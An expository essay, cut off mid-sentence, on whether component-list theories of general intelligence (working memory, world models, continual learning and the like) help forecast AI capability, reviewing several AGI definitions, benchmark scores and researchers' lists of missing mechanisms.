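# Are component-list theories of general intelligence useful for forecasting AI capability?

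## What a component list is and what a forecast needs from it

A component-list theory of general intelligence holds that the ability to handle many different kinds of task consists of a small number of components working together, typically including a world model, working memory and analogy. Psychologists drew up such lists for people long before anyone applied them to machines. AI researchers also use them for forecasting. A forecaster who knows the components can check which ones current systems lack, then estimate how long the missing ones will take to develop.

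*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, and gives each a tenth of the total score. It then names remaining obstacles, including hallucination and continual learning, and concludes that a full score is "unlikely in the next year". The paper gets from the missing parts to a date in a single sentence, although that step needs the most support.

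### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Developers usually then train it further on instructions and graded answers. The parameters normally stay fixed after release.

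The context window is all the text a model can process at once, including the user's request and the model's own answer so far. Developers often surround the model with a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, stored notes or a fixed procedure. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

Four ingredients come up again and again on the lists:

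- A world model is an internal representation of how an environment works, which a system can use to predict what happens next.
- Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate information during a task, as in mental arithmetic.
- Analogy means applying the relations found in one case to another case with different elements, as when a student uses what she knows about water in pipes to reason about electric current.
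- Continual learning is lasting learning from new experience after training and release. A model that picks up a user's preferences during a conversation normally loses them once the text leaves the context window, unless the scaffold has saved a note.

### Three meanings of "component"

The word "component" can refer to an ability, a factor or a mechanism. Working memory appears in the literature as all three.

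An ability is something a system can do, measured by its performance regardless of how it works inside. Hendrycks and colleagues list working memory as an ability in this sense. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) does the same in Google DeepMind's rival list of ten components. It focuses on what a system accomplishes, "not on how it does so". A common test of working memory is the n-back task, in which a person sees a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier.

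A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on another, the correlation is positive. A factor is a statistical dimension that summarises correlated test scores across a group of people or models. In *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013) analysed the scores of 262 adults on four kinds of working-memory test. After they allowed for measurement error, one broad factor accounted for 79% to 100% of the differences in scores on each kind. This factor correlated 0.83 with a factor for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. The researchers use "working-memory capacity" for the dimension on which people differ and "working memory" for the hypothetical system behind it. Many other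 writers don't make this distinction.

That hypothetical system is a mechanism, meaning a part or process inside a larger system that produces an ability. The best-known proposal for humans is Alan Baddeley's. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as a central executive that directs attention, plus two temporary stores, one for speech and one for images and locations. Researchers can rarely tell from test scores alone whether such parts exist. They have to look inside the system or interfere with it, for example by ablation, which means removing or disabling one part to see which abilities the system loses.

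Evidence about an ability may not identify the mechanism behind it. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 language models on the n-back task, which asks whether the current letter matches the one n letters back. Their median sensitivity, a measure on which 0 means guessing, fell from 2.57 at one letter back to 0.52 at six. At two back, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures (letters that match the one at a neighbouring position instead) and to only 4% of other non-matching letters. Humans show the same pattern, which psychologists usually attribute to difficulty selecting the right item from competing items in a limited store. But a language model doesn't need such a store here, because the whole sequence stays in its context window.

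The difficulty must therefore arise when the model retrieves a letter and uses it. Models retrieve through attention, which gives each earlier position a weight and takes the weighted average of what those positions contain. Attention may give the most weight to the wrong letter, or it may give the most weight to the right letter while the contents of nearby letters corrupt the answer. Both explanations predict the same errors, so we couldn't tell which is correct by collecting more n-back scores of this kind.

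Gong's tests of the models' internals support the interference explanation. When models missed a true match at two back, the parts of the network that perform the task ("attention heads") pointed away from the correct position only 16% of the time. On false alarms attention did go to the lure, but a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity in 95% of cases that the letter was in the wrong place. Blurring the identity of the competing letters raised sensitivity in 42 of 43 comparisons, while sharpening attention hardly helped. Gong also confirmed that the ten most important heads mattered for the task. Replacing their output with its average lowered sensitivity in 42 of 43 comparisons, while doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers had no effect. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, so this bottleneck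 may not exist in the strongest systems, though the gap between behaviour and mechanism would remain.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that n-back measures a language model's ability to look things up in its context window, not its working memory. They asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and then asked in separate trials whether the number was 1, 2, and so on. If a model has settled on a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" must add up to 1 across the ten questions. For 11 of the 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, they added up to less than 0.05, because the models answered "no" almost every time, whichever number they were asked about. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for working memory in text. The two findings are compatible, because Hendrycks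 and colleagues tested whether a system can use information in its context window, while Huang, Sun and colleagues tested whether it can hold something it has never written down.

Factors are also a poor guide to mechanisms. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how psychologists habitually infer from positive correlations between test scores that some underlying attribute must be producing them. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* quotes an older warning that a claim about mental processes "does not logically follow" from such results. Working memory illustrates the problem. Wilhelm and colleagues set out three theories that all predict a broad overlap between working-memory tests but attribute it to different things, namely control of attention, a small short-term store combined with search through longer-term memory, or the ability to bind items to positions.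 Their own data lean towards binding, but they needed a detailed comparison of several kinds of test to show this.

A factor that describes how people differ from one another may not describe how any one person's performance varies. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues had 101 young adults repeat nine tasks on about 100 days each. The pattern of correlations across people did not match how individuals' performance varied from day to day. After the researchers removed long-term trends such as practice effects, they found that for almost all the tasks, predictions based on the pattern across people were no better than guessing each person's own average. A factor found across a hundred AI models could likewise be real without corresponding to a part inside any of them.

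### Two forecasting jobs

People who ask what AI will be able to do may be trying to do either of two things. One is to predict how an existing model will do on a new task. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a particular model can summarise its patient records already has the model and can test it on whatever it likes beforehand. A component list would help if the hospital could learn something about how the model would do on the untested task from its ability profile, which is a set of scores, one for each ability.

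The other job is to predict what future models will be able to do by a given date. The forecaster can't test models that don't exist yet, and must judge how fast each component will improve, perhaps through methods nobody has invented. Success at one job is little evidence of success at the other. For example, a profile might show exactly why today's models fail at a task without helping to predict when later models will succeed.

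### Five requirements

To support a forecast, a list must first have measurable components, and measuring them is hard even in people. *A task is a task is a task* compares two standard kinds of working-memory test, n-back and complex span (remembering items while doing a second task). A meta-analysis had found a correlation of only 0.20 between them, but it rose to 0.69 with several tasks of each kind and a correction for measurement error and differences in content. A forecaster relying on one test of each kind could easily have concluded that they measured different things. AI scores can also mislead in other ways. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) points out that a low score may mean that the model misunderstood the task. Burnell and colleagues note that a model with internet access may pass a test of remembered facts by searching for them.

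The list must also be complete. If it omits something that general intelligence requires, a forecaster will announce general intelligence too early, once a system has everything on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues call their conception "not exhaustive", and Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop capabilities that don't fit their list well. Both lists have ten entries, but they differ in what they count as a component. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, which has no heading on the other list. They also place working memory under executive functions, the abilities that organise behaviour around a goal, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it its own heading.

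A complete list can still include components that a system does not need. A strong correlation between a component and intelligence does not show that the component is necessary. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve pattern puzzles, a standard measure of fluid intelligence, while doing a secondary task that loaded one part of working memory. Loading the central executive lowered the puzzle scores, but the effect explained only 15% of the variance in them, compared with 40% when the researchers used working-memory tests instead of puzzles. So working memory contributes to reasoning, but much else must contribute too. They also review a meta-analysis of 87 training studies, in which practice on working-memory tasks brought almost no gain on measures related to intelligence. However, the training only modestly improved scores on working-memory tests that people had not practised, so the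 result is limited evidence about whether intelligence depends on working memory.

Compensation, where a strong ability makes up for a weak one on the same task, makes it harder to tell which components a machine needs. Developers already use long context windows in place of lasting memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that takes a lot of compute and will not work for tasks requiring weeks of accumulated context. If they are wrong, a forecaster who assumes such tasks require continual learning will predict them too late. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the links between their ten faculties and real-world performance still need to be shown empirically.

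To forecast future models, a forecaster must also be able to estimate when each component will improve. If larger training runs improve all the components together, the list may add little to a single trend line. If progress on one component depends on an invention that hasn't been made yet, there may be no trend to extend. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories, and a forecaster can't estimate from those two scores when the score will rise.

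Finally, the list needs a rule for combining its components. A system that scores 100% on nine of ten components and 0% on the tenth gets 90% under a simple average, but 0% if the weakest component sets the level. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the components equally and describe this as one possible choice, yet they also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They warn that a system with 90% overall but nothing for long-term memory storage would be severely limited. A bottleneck is a component that limits the whole system however strong the others are, and the list alone isn't enough to tell whether it contains one. The right rule may well differ from task to task.

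### The main views

Researchers disagree about how much of this a short list can supply, and five positions recur.

- Some score AI systems against a list of human abilities and read the gaps in the profile as the distance still to go.
- Others name mechanisms that they believe current AI lacks, such as a world model or continual learning, and expect general intelligence only after someone builds them.
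- Those who favour one general scale hold that scores on different tests rise together closely enough for a single number to track progress.
- A nearly opposite position takes intelligence to be a very large number of particular skills, far too many for a short list.
- On a prediction-first view, the test of any list is whether it forecasts performance better than simpler methods do, whatever intelligence turns out to consist of.

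## The case for scoring AI against a list of human abilities

The case for scoring AI against human abilities starts from the fact that people are the only known example of general intelligence. Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which abilities people have and designing tests to isolate each one. Researchers can give the same kinds of test to a machine and base forecasts on where it falls short of people.

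Testing each ability separately can reveal weaknesses that tests of complex tasks miss. Current AI systems are "jagged", meaning that they do very well at some things and badly at others that most people find easy. A system can use its strengths to compensate for its weaknesses, so success on a hard task doesn't show that it has every ability a person would use for it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore test narrow abilities directly, and they found that AI systems with impressive results on complex benchmarks could pass only about half of the tests, many of which are simple.

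An explicit list also makes claims about AGI easier to check. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test.

### How the ten abilities are graded

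Hendrycks and colleagues divide each of their ten abilities into narrower ones and give each of these a fixed number of percentage points. A system earns the points by reaching a set standard:

- Arithmetic is worth 2 points, and a score above 95% on a collection of school word problems is normally enough to earn both.
- Induction, or working out a rule from examples, is worth 4 points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers present the puzzles both as pictures and in words. In each format a system gets nothing if it is below the human median, 1 point from the 50th percentile and 2 points from the 90th.
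- Long-term memory storage is worth 10 points. In one test, the grader shows the system a 3,000-word story and asks about the plot in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system can't use external tools.

The definition is a set of task descriptions, not a fixed dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task, and they advise graders to reword questions in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. This should keep the definition usable after particular benchmarks become too easy. It also leaves much to judgement, so two careful graders could give the same system different totals.

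| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, understanding what others believe | 0 | 7 |
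| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information across sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting and comparing quickly | 3 | 3 |
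| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Another 10 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. On memory retrieval, both models earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucination.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores for only these two models, although developers had released several stronger ones. The 57% figure therefore describes the AI of mid-2025.

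### From gaps to dates

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) used the profile to make a forecast. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. The article was partly a response to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said AGI was around a decade away.

Khoja and Hiscott set aside the abilities in which models already matched people and sorted the remaining gaps by the size of the advance each would need. "Business-as-usual" research and engineering brings incremental improvements. A "standard breakthrough" is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which came out in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. A "paradigm shift" would reshape the field as much as the pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

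They classed nearly every gap as business-as-usual. Their evidence is strongest for abilities on which scores were already rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for locations, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. For hallucination, they compared models from different developers. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often. If one developer has reduced the problem, others can probably do the same with known methods.

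The evidence on world models is much weaker. IntPhys 2, a benchmark from Meta, tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott acknowledge that some researchers, such as Yann LeCun, think world models will take a more fundamental advance, but they expect ordinary engineering may be enough, because general progress in AI tends to raise many scores at once. They may be right, but their argument relies on the overall trend and very little on the list.

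Continual learning is the only gap on their list that they think needs a breakthrough. They expect a standard breakthrough to be enough, rather than a paradigm shift, because the leading companies are working on the problem and researchers already have candidate methods.

Khoja, speaking only for himself, then gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The article does not calculate these dates from the three classes, so it is hard to tell how much later the dates would be if, for example, world models also needed a breakthrough.

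Khoja's forecast can't come true until a model earns more than half of the points for memory storage, because the threshold is 95% and a model with no storage points can score at most 90%. Avoiding hallucination matters much less because it is worth only 4 points. A model that hallucinated as often as GPT-5 but was perfect in every other respect would score 96%, which is above the threshold.

A much cruder method gives nearly the same date. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the total rose by about one point a month. At that rate it would pass 95% around September 2028, a few months before Khoja's 50% date. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and the agreement may be a coincidence, but it leaves unclear how much the ability-by-ability analysis contributed to the forecast. The analysis more clearly helps people who disagree about the date identify which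 gap they disagree about.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues also measure AI against human abilities, but they think earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues included them because they also want to know how well a system combines its faculties.

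In their evaluation, researchers first give the system a broad set of tests for each faculty, using questions that have been kept private and independently audited. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

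The result is a profile with no total. This avoids the problem of choosing weights, but it also leaves a forecaster without a single number to predict. Burnell and colleagues describe some landmarks, such as scoring above the human median on all ten faculties. Well under half of the human sample would probably meet that standard, because a person who is above the median on one ability is often below it on another. Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on everything, they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

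Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory, long-term storage and retrieval separately. Burnell and colleagues do not organize their list around short-term and long-term memory, because they regard these as mechanisms of the human brain that AI may not share. They would also test a whole product, including its built-in tools. A system that saves notes between sessions might therefore do well on their memory tests but score zero for storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. The date when AI counts as having long-term memory could depend on which list the forecaster uses.

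The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a third list in 2025. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI on a five-level scale in each of nine areas of human ability, including language, vision and social interaction.

The three profiles in the DeepMind paper belong to hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for much of the list. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition to create more tests on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests. Entrants designed tests for the five faculties where they were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

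One of the winning teams built Turn Bench, a set of simple games for testing executive functions, which team member zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In one group of games, the player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm to produce them, and the goal changes partway through. Some models noticed the change but kept to the old plan. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote that committing to a farm had been a critical mistake and then went on building it. A second group of games, based on battles between creatures with hidden strengths, was harder for the models, but all five people who tried it found it trivial.

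On another entry, *Prajna-Bench* (2026), seven models scored between 0.30 and 0.58 for metacognition. The judging drew some criticism. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that online commenters dismissed another winning entry as AI-generated. The competition has produced new tests, but a few scores from separate teams fall far short of the profile that Burnell and colleagues want, and five testers are not a representative sample.

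### What the scores leave open

Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, planning is worth 1 point and a natural-sounding voice is worth 3. They defend weighting the ten broad abilities equally as a way to stay agnostic. Reasoning tests predict well how people do on other tests, but this may not hold for AI, so they saw no basis for giving reasoning more than a tenth. This is a good reason not to copy weights from human psychology, but the total still depends on the weights chosen. Counting the three memory abilities twice would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 50%, while counting knowledge, literacy and mathematics twice would raise it to 66%. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the full profile alongside the total. That largely solves the problem when describing an existing model, but it doesn't help with Khoja's forecast, which predicts the total.

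A more serious worry is that a human test may measure something different in a machine. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven-style puzzles when they receive a description in words instead of the picture. An engineer also found that models did much worse on puzzles from ARC-AGI, another reasoning benchmark, when he enlarged them without changing their logic. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' main difficulty is seeing the puzzle, not reasoning about it. If so, GPT-5 lost some of its reasoning points because of weak vision, which also lowers its scores for working memory and visual processing. A single improvement in vision could then raise three of the ten scores, and a forecaster who treated the three gaps as separate problems would underestimate the pace of progress.

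It can also be unclear what system a test is measuring. ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar environments where it has to work out the goals and rules itself. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Psychologists testing people don't normally have to decide whether recent memory counts as part of what they are testing.

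Even a sound test of an ability may be a poor guide to how well an AI system does practical work. zxsimon points out that decades of research link human test scores to professional success, but that little comparable evidence exists for language models. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues concede that anyone deploying a system still has to test it on the actual workflow.

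A system could also pass every test and still lack something important. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, so a gap there would be no surprise. Reliability is a less obvious omission, since a system may be able to do something without doing it consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly (2026) announced a separate Google test of reliability with 544 prompts, eight months after co-writing the DeepMind framework. Researchers can add missing abilities to a list once they notice them, but it is harder to know what passing the tests implies about abilities nobody tested. Human tests can be short because a person who passes them usually has many related abilities as well. That inference is unsafe for AI because its abilities are jagged, which is also the main reason for testing each one separately.

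The most important objection for forecasting is that an ability with a score of zero has no trend to extrapolate. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 7 on reasoning, 6 on hearing and 4 on vision, but still zero on memory storage. Nobody could have predicted from the four zeros in 2023 which three would rise.

Some zeros are less of a problem because they result from where the researchers set the pass mark. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, which requires more than 80% on each of several benchmarks, even though it did far better than GPT-4o on SPACE. A model earns no points for avoiding hallucination until its hallucination rate on SimpleQA falls below 5%, so a drop from 30% to 6% would not change its grade. In such cases a forecaster can ignore the grade and follow the underlying benchmark.

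Memory storage is different, because a model whose parameters stay fixed after release has no partial ability to track. Khoja and Hiscott call it the most uncertain of all the gaps and forecast it by comparing it with an earlier breakthrough. But even if AI research produces an advance of that size every few years, we can't infer from this when one will solve this problem. To do better, a forecaster would have to judge the proposed solutions themselves. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience.

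## The case for naming the mechanisms that AI still lacks

Some researchers name mechanisms that they think someone must invent before general intelligence is possible. If they are right, rising test scores can mislead a forecaster, because a system may keep improving at familiar kinds of task without getting any closer to having those mechanisms.

### Two lists from cognitive science

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) takes its list from research on how children learn. Infants have intuitive physics, so they expect objects to persist and not to pass through one another. They also have intuitive psychology, so they expect other people to act on goals. Building on this knowledge, children learn quickly by forming causal models, which represent what makes things happen. Compositionality (combining familiar parts into new ideas) and learning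 to learn (using experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones) make their learning faster still.

The main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a neural network that learned Atari games by trial and error, trained on Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours. It reached less than 10% of the score of a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later networks reached up to 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was still close to random play after its first two hours of training.

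People can also apply what they have learned to new goals. Someone who knows the game can immediately aim for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by a narrow margin. DQN would need retraining for each new goal. Lake and colleagues infer that people learn a model of the game, which they can use for any goal, whereas DQN learns which moves earn points.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus named four requirements for AI that applies its knowledge reliably in unfamiliar situations: a hybrid architecture that joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and cognitive models. He uses "cognitive model" to mean a running record of who and what is in a situation and how it changes.

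Marcus illustrated the lack of such records with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's, it placed them "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Both answers were of the right kind, a place and a number, but the model had not kept track of the facts. Marcus predicted that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2", and thought more data alone probably wouldn't help.

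### LeCun's architecture

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further than a list. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a complete design. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, which work together in a cycle:

1. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task. In an example from VentureBeat, the task is to drive in a nail with whatever is at hand, so the configurator sets perception to look for heavy, solid objects.
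2. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts the states that these actions would lead to. It also fills in what the sensors missed.
5. The cost module scores the predicted states. One part has fixed rules and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the machine. Another part, the critic, learns to predict later discomfort.
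6. The actor adjusts its sequence until the predicted cost is as low as it can get, carries out only the first action, and the cycle begins again.

The sixth module, short-term memory, keeps track of the current and predicted states and their costs throughout.

The system would plan at several levels. Someone making crêpes first decides to mix the ingredients, and mixing then becomes a subgoal for the level that controls the hands. The world model would predict abstract summaries instead of every detail. A driver, for example, has to anticipate the other cars but not the leaves on the trees.

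*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that every module except the actor and the fixed part of the cost is a neural network that learns from data. LeCun therefore specified the parts and the connections between them, but left most of their contents to training. Meta AI also listed three open problems in the design: how to train the critic, how to build the configurator and how to use the short-term memory.

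LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models. Brown University (2026) reports that the company has raised over $1 billion and that LeCun called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He has a large commercial stake in being right, although he held the view before he founded the company. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he granted that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences. His evidence against them was that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He makes the same argument about domestic robots in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026).

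### Hassabis and Patel

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has named missing parts in interviews, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* collects several of them. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. He asked whether a system with only the information Einstein had could come up with relativity. He later added continual learning and world models. 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (June 2026) covered an interview in which he argued that longer context windows would not be enough, because agents also need to consolidate what they learn and avoid forgetting it.

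Hassabis has nevertheless shortened his forecast for AGI to two to three years and proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concentrates on one mechanism, continual learning. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Nobody would learn to play that way, even if the notes were excellent. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does.

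### What the lists predict

Most of these claims came with examples, not precise forecasts. The table restates each one more strictly than the original, in a form that could prove false.

| List | What is missing | What should remain out of reach without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | Intuitive physics and psychology, causal models, compositionality, learning to learn | Matching a person at an unfamiliar game after equal practice, then switching goals without retraining |
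| Marcus | Hybrid architecture, knowledge, reasoning, cognitive models | Reliably keeping track of people and objects in simple stories, however large the training set |
| LeCun | A world model learned from sensory data, with planning and memory built around it | Driving anywhere a person can, or doing unfamiliar housework without special training |
| Hassabis | Continual learning, world models, consistent reasoning, hierarchical planning, inventing hypotheses | Producing a theory as original as relativity from what was known beforehand |
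| Patel | Continual learning | Improving over months in an office job as a new employee would |

A fair test also has to settle in advance what counts as a current method. In a 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. If a company added a lasting memory and a physics simulator to an LLM, and the result passed every test in the table, LeCun could say that the additions proved his point, while his opponents could say that an LLM had succeeded. Only Patel's entry gives a date for the missing mechanism itself. Without a date, a prediction that a method will fail can go unrefuted for any number of years and still turn out wrong.

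### Where the lists conflict

Everyone in the table except Patel includes some kind of internal model, but they mean different things by it. Marcus means a record of the particular people and objects in a situation, LeCun means a predictor of actions' results, and Lake and colleagues mean an explanation of causes. A system that keeps perfect track of a novel's characters might still be unable to predict how a stack of plates will fall.

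Other researchers use the term "world model" even more broadly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it also covers video generators and learned simulators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains the phrase has become a label for everything current AI lacks. Forecasters can't use a label that broad to predict failures, because it can explain any failure after the fact.

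LeCun and Marcus also disagree about the remedy. LeCun thinks machines should learn from video and other sensory data rather than text. Marcus doubted that a wider range of input would fix the problem, and pointed out that blind children develop rich internal models. LeCun might therefore see real progress in an ordinary neural network trained on enormous amounts of video, while Marcus would think it repeated the old mistake.

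The older lists, by Lake and colleagues and by Marcus, also do not include continual learning as a separate item. Newer lists treat it as central, and Patel regards it as the main obstacle. A forecaster who had treated either older list as complete would have been waiting for the wrong set of inventions, though Lake and colleagues said they did not intend theirs to be complete.

People can agree about what is missing and still disagree about dates. *Real AGI* lists components much like the others, including reasoning, reflection, autonomy and continuous learning, but predicts that each will be fairly easy to add because an LLM can do most of the work. Some commenters replied that connecting the parts would be the hard step. One participant had worked on two large projects to connect the components of cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the mind built from such parts. This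 person called the experience "a nightmare" but still expected LLMs to make the job much easier.

### Forecasting each problem separately

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* argues that Hassabis's list of missing capabilities is hard to reconcile with his dates for AGI. It suggests that researchers could ask people to forecast continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and creative idea generation separately, rather than asking only when AGI will arrive. Forecasters would first look up how long each problem has been open. Papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, go back to the early 1990s. The post's guess is that many or most people would then give later dates for AGI, but it has no survey to support this.

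Arithmetic gives the guess some support. If AGI requires solving all five problems, it can't arrive before the last of them is solved. If a forecaster gives each problem a 50% chance of being solved by 2030, and the five are independent, the chance that all of them are solved by then is only about 3%. For the overall chance to be 50%, each problem would need a chance of about 87%.

But the problems are unlikely to be independent. The same hardware, money and researchers affect all of them, and one commenter on *Real AGI* expects AI systems to help build their successors, so that progress on one problem would speed up the rest. If the five always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 50% rather than 3%. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each problem is to be solved given that the others have been. That is much harder than forecasting them one at a time,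 but multiplying the separate probabilities would make AGI look further away than it is.

The age of a problem is also weak evidence about how long it will last. Lake and colleagues wrote in 2016 that machines lagged "strikingly" behind people in language, which researchers had worked on for decades, and language models became fluent within a few years. Assessing each gap separately doesn't always lead to a late forecast, either. Khoja and Hiscott did this and judged that only continual learning needed a breakthrough, yet Khoja still put the halfway point at 2028. Naming the gaps is useful mainly because it makes forecasters state which problem they expect to be slow to solve.

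### Mechanisms that nobody designed

The main objection to waiting for inventions is that training may produce a mechanism without anyone designing it. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as board games and speech recognition, were closed-ended, while common sense is not. He also considered whether networks form internal models by themselves, but dismissed strong claims that they do because the networks adapted badly. For example, moving the paddle up a few pixels in the Atari game Breakout ruined a trained network's play.

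Lake and colleagues were more cautious, calling their list "agnostic" about whether a system learns the ingredients or starts with them. But they doubted that standard training could build the ingredients from scratch in a network with a fixed design, and thought this might be unfeasible with any amount of data. They therefore disagree with Sutton's side about which training methods are powerful enough. A forecaster who waits for someone to announce a new module could miss a mechanism that has already formed inside an ordinary network.

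### A proof that general agents need a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can simply react to the world in front of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this is impossible for a certain kind of general agent. They made four assumptions:

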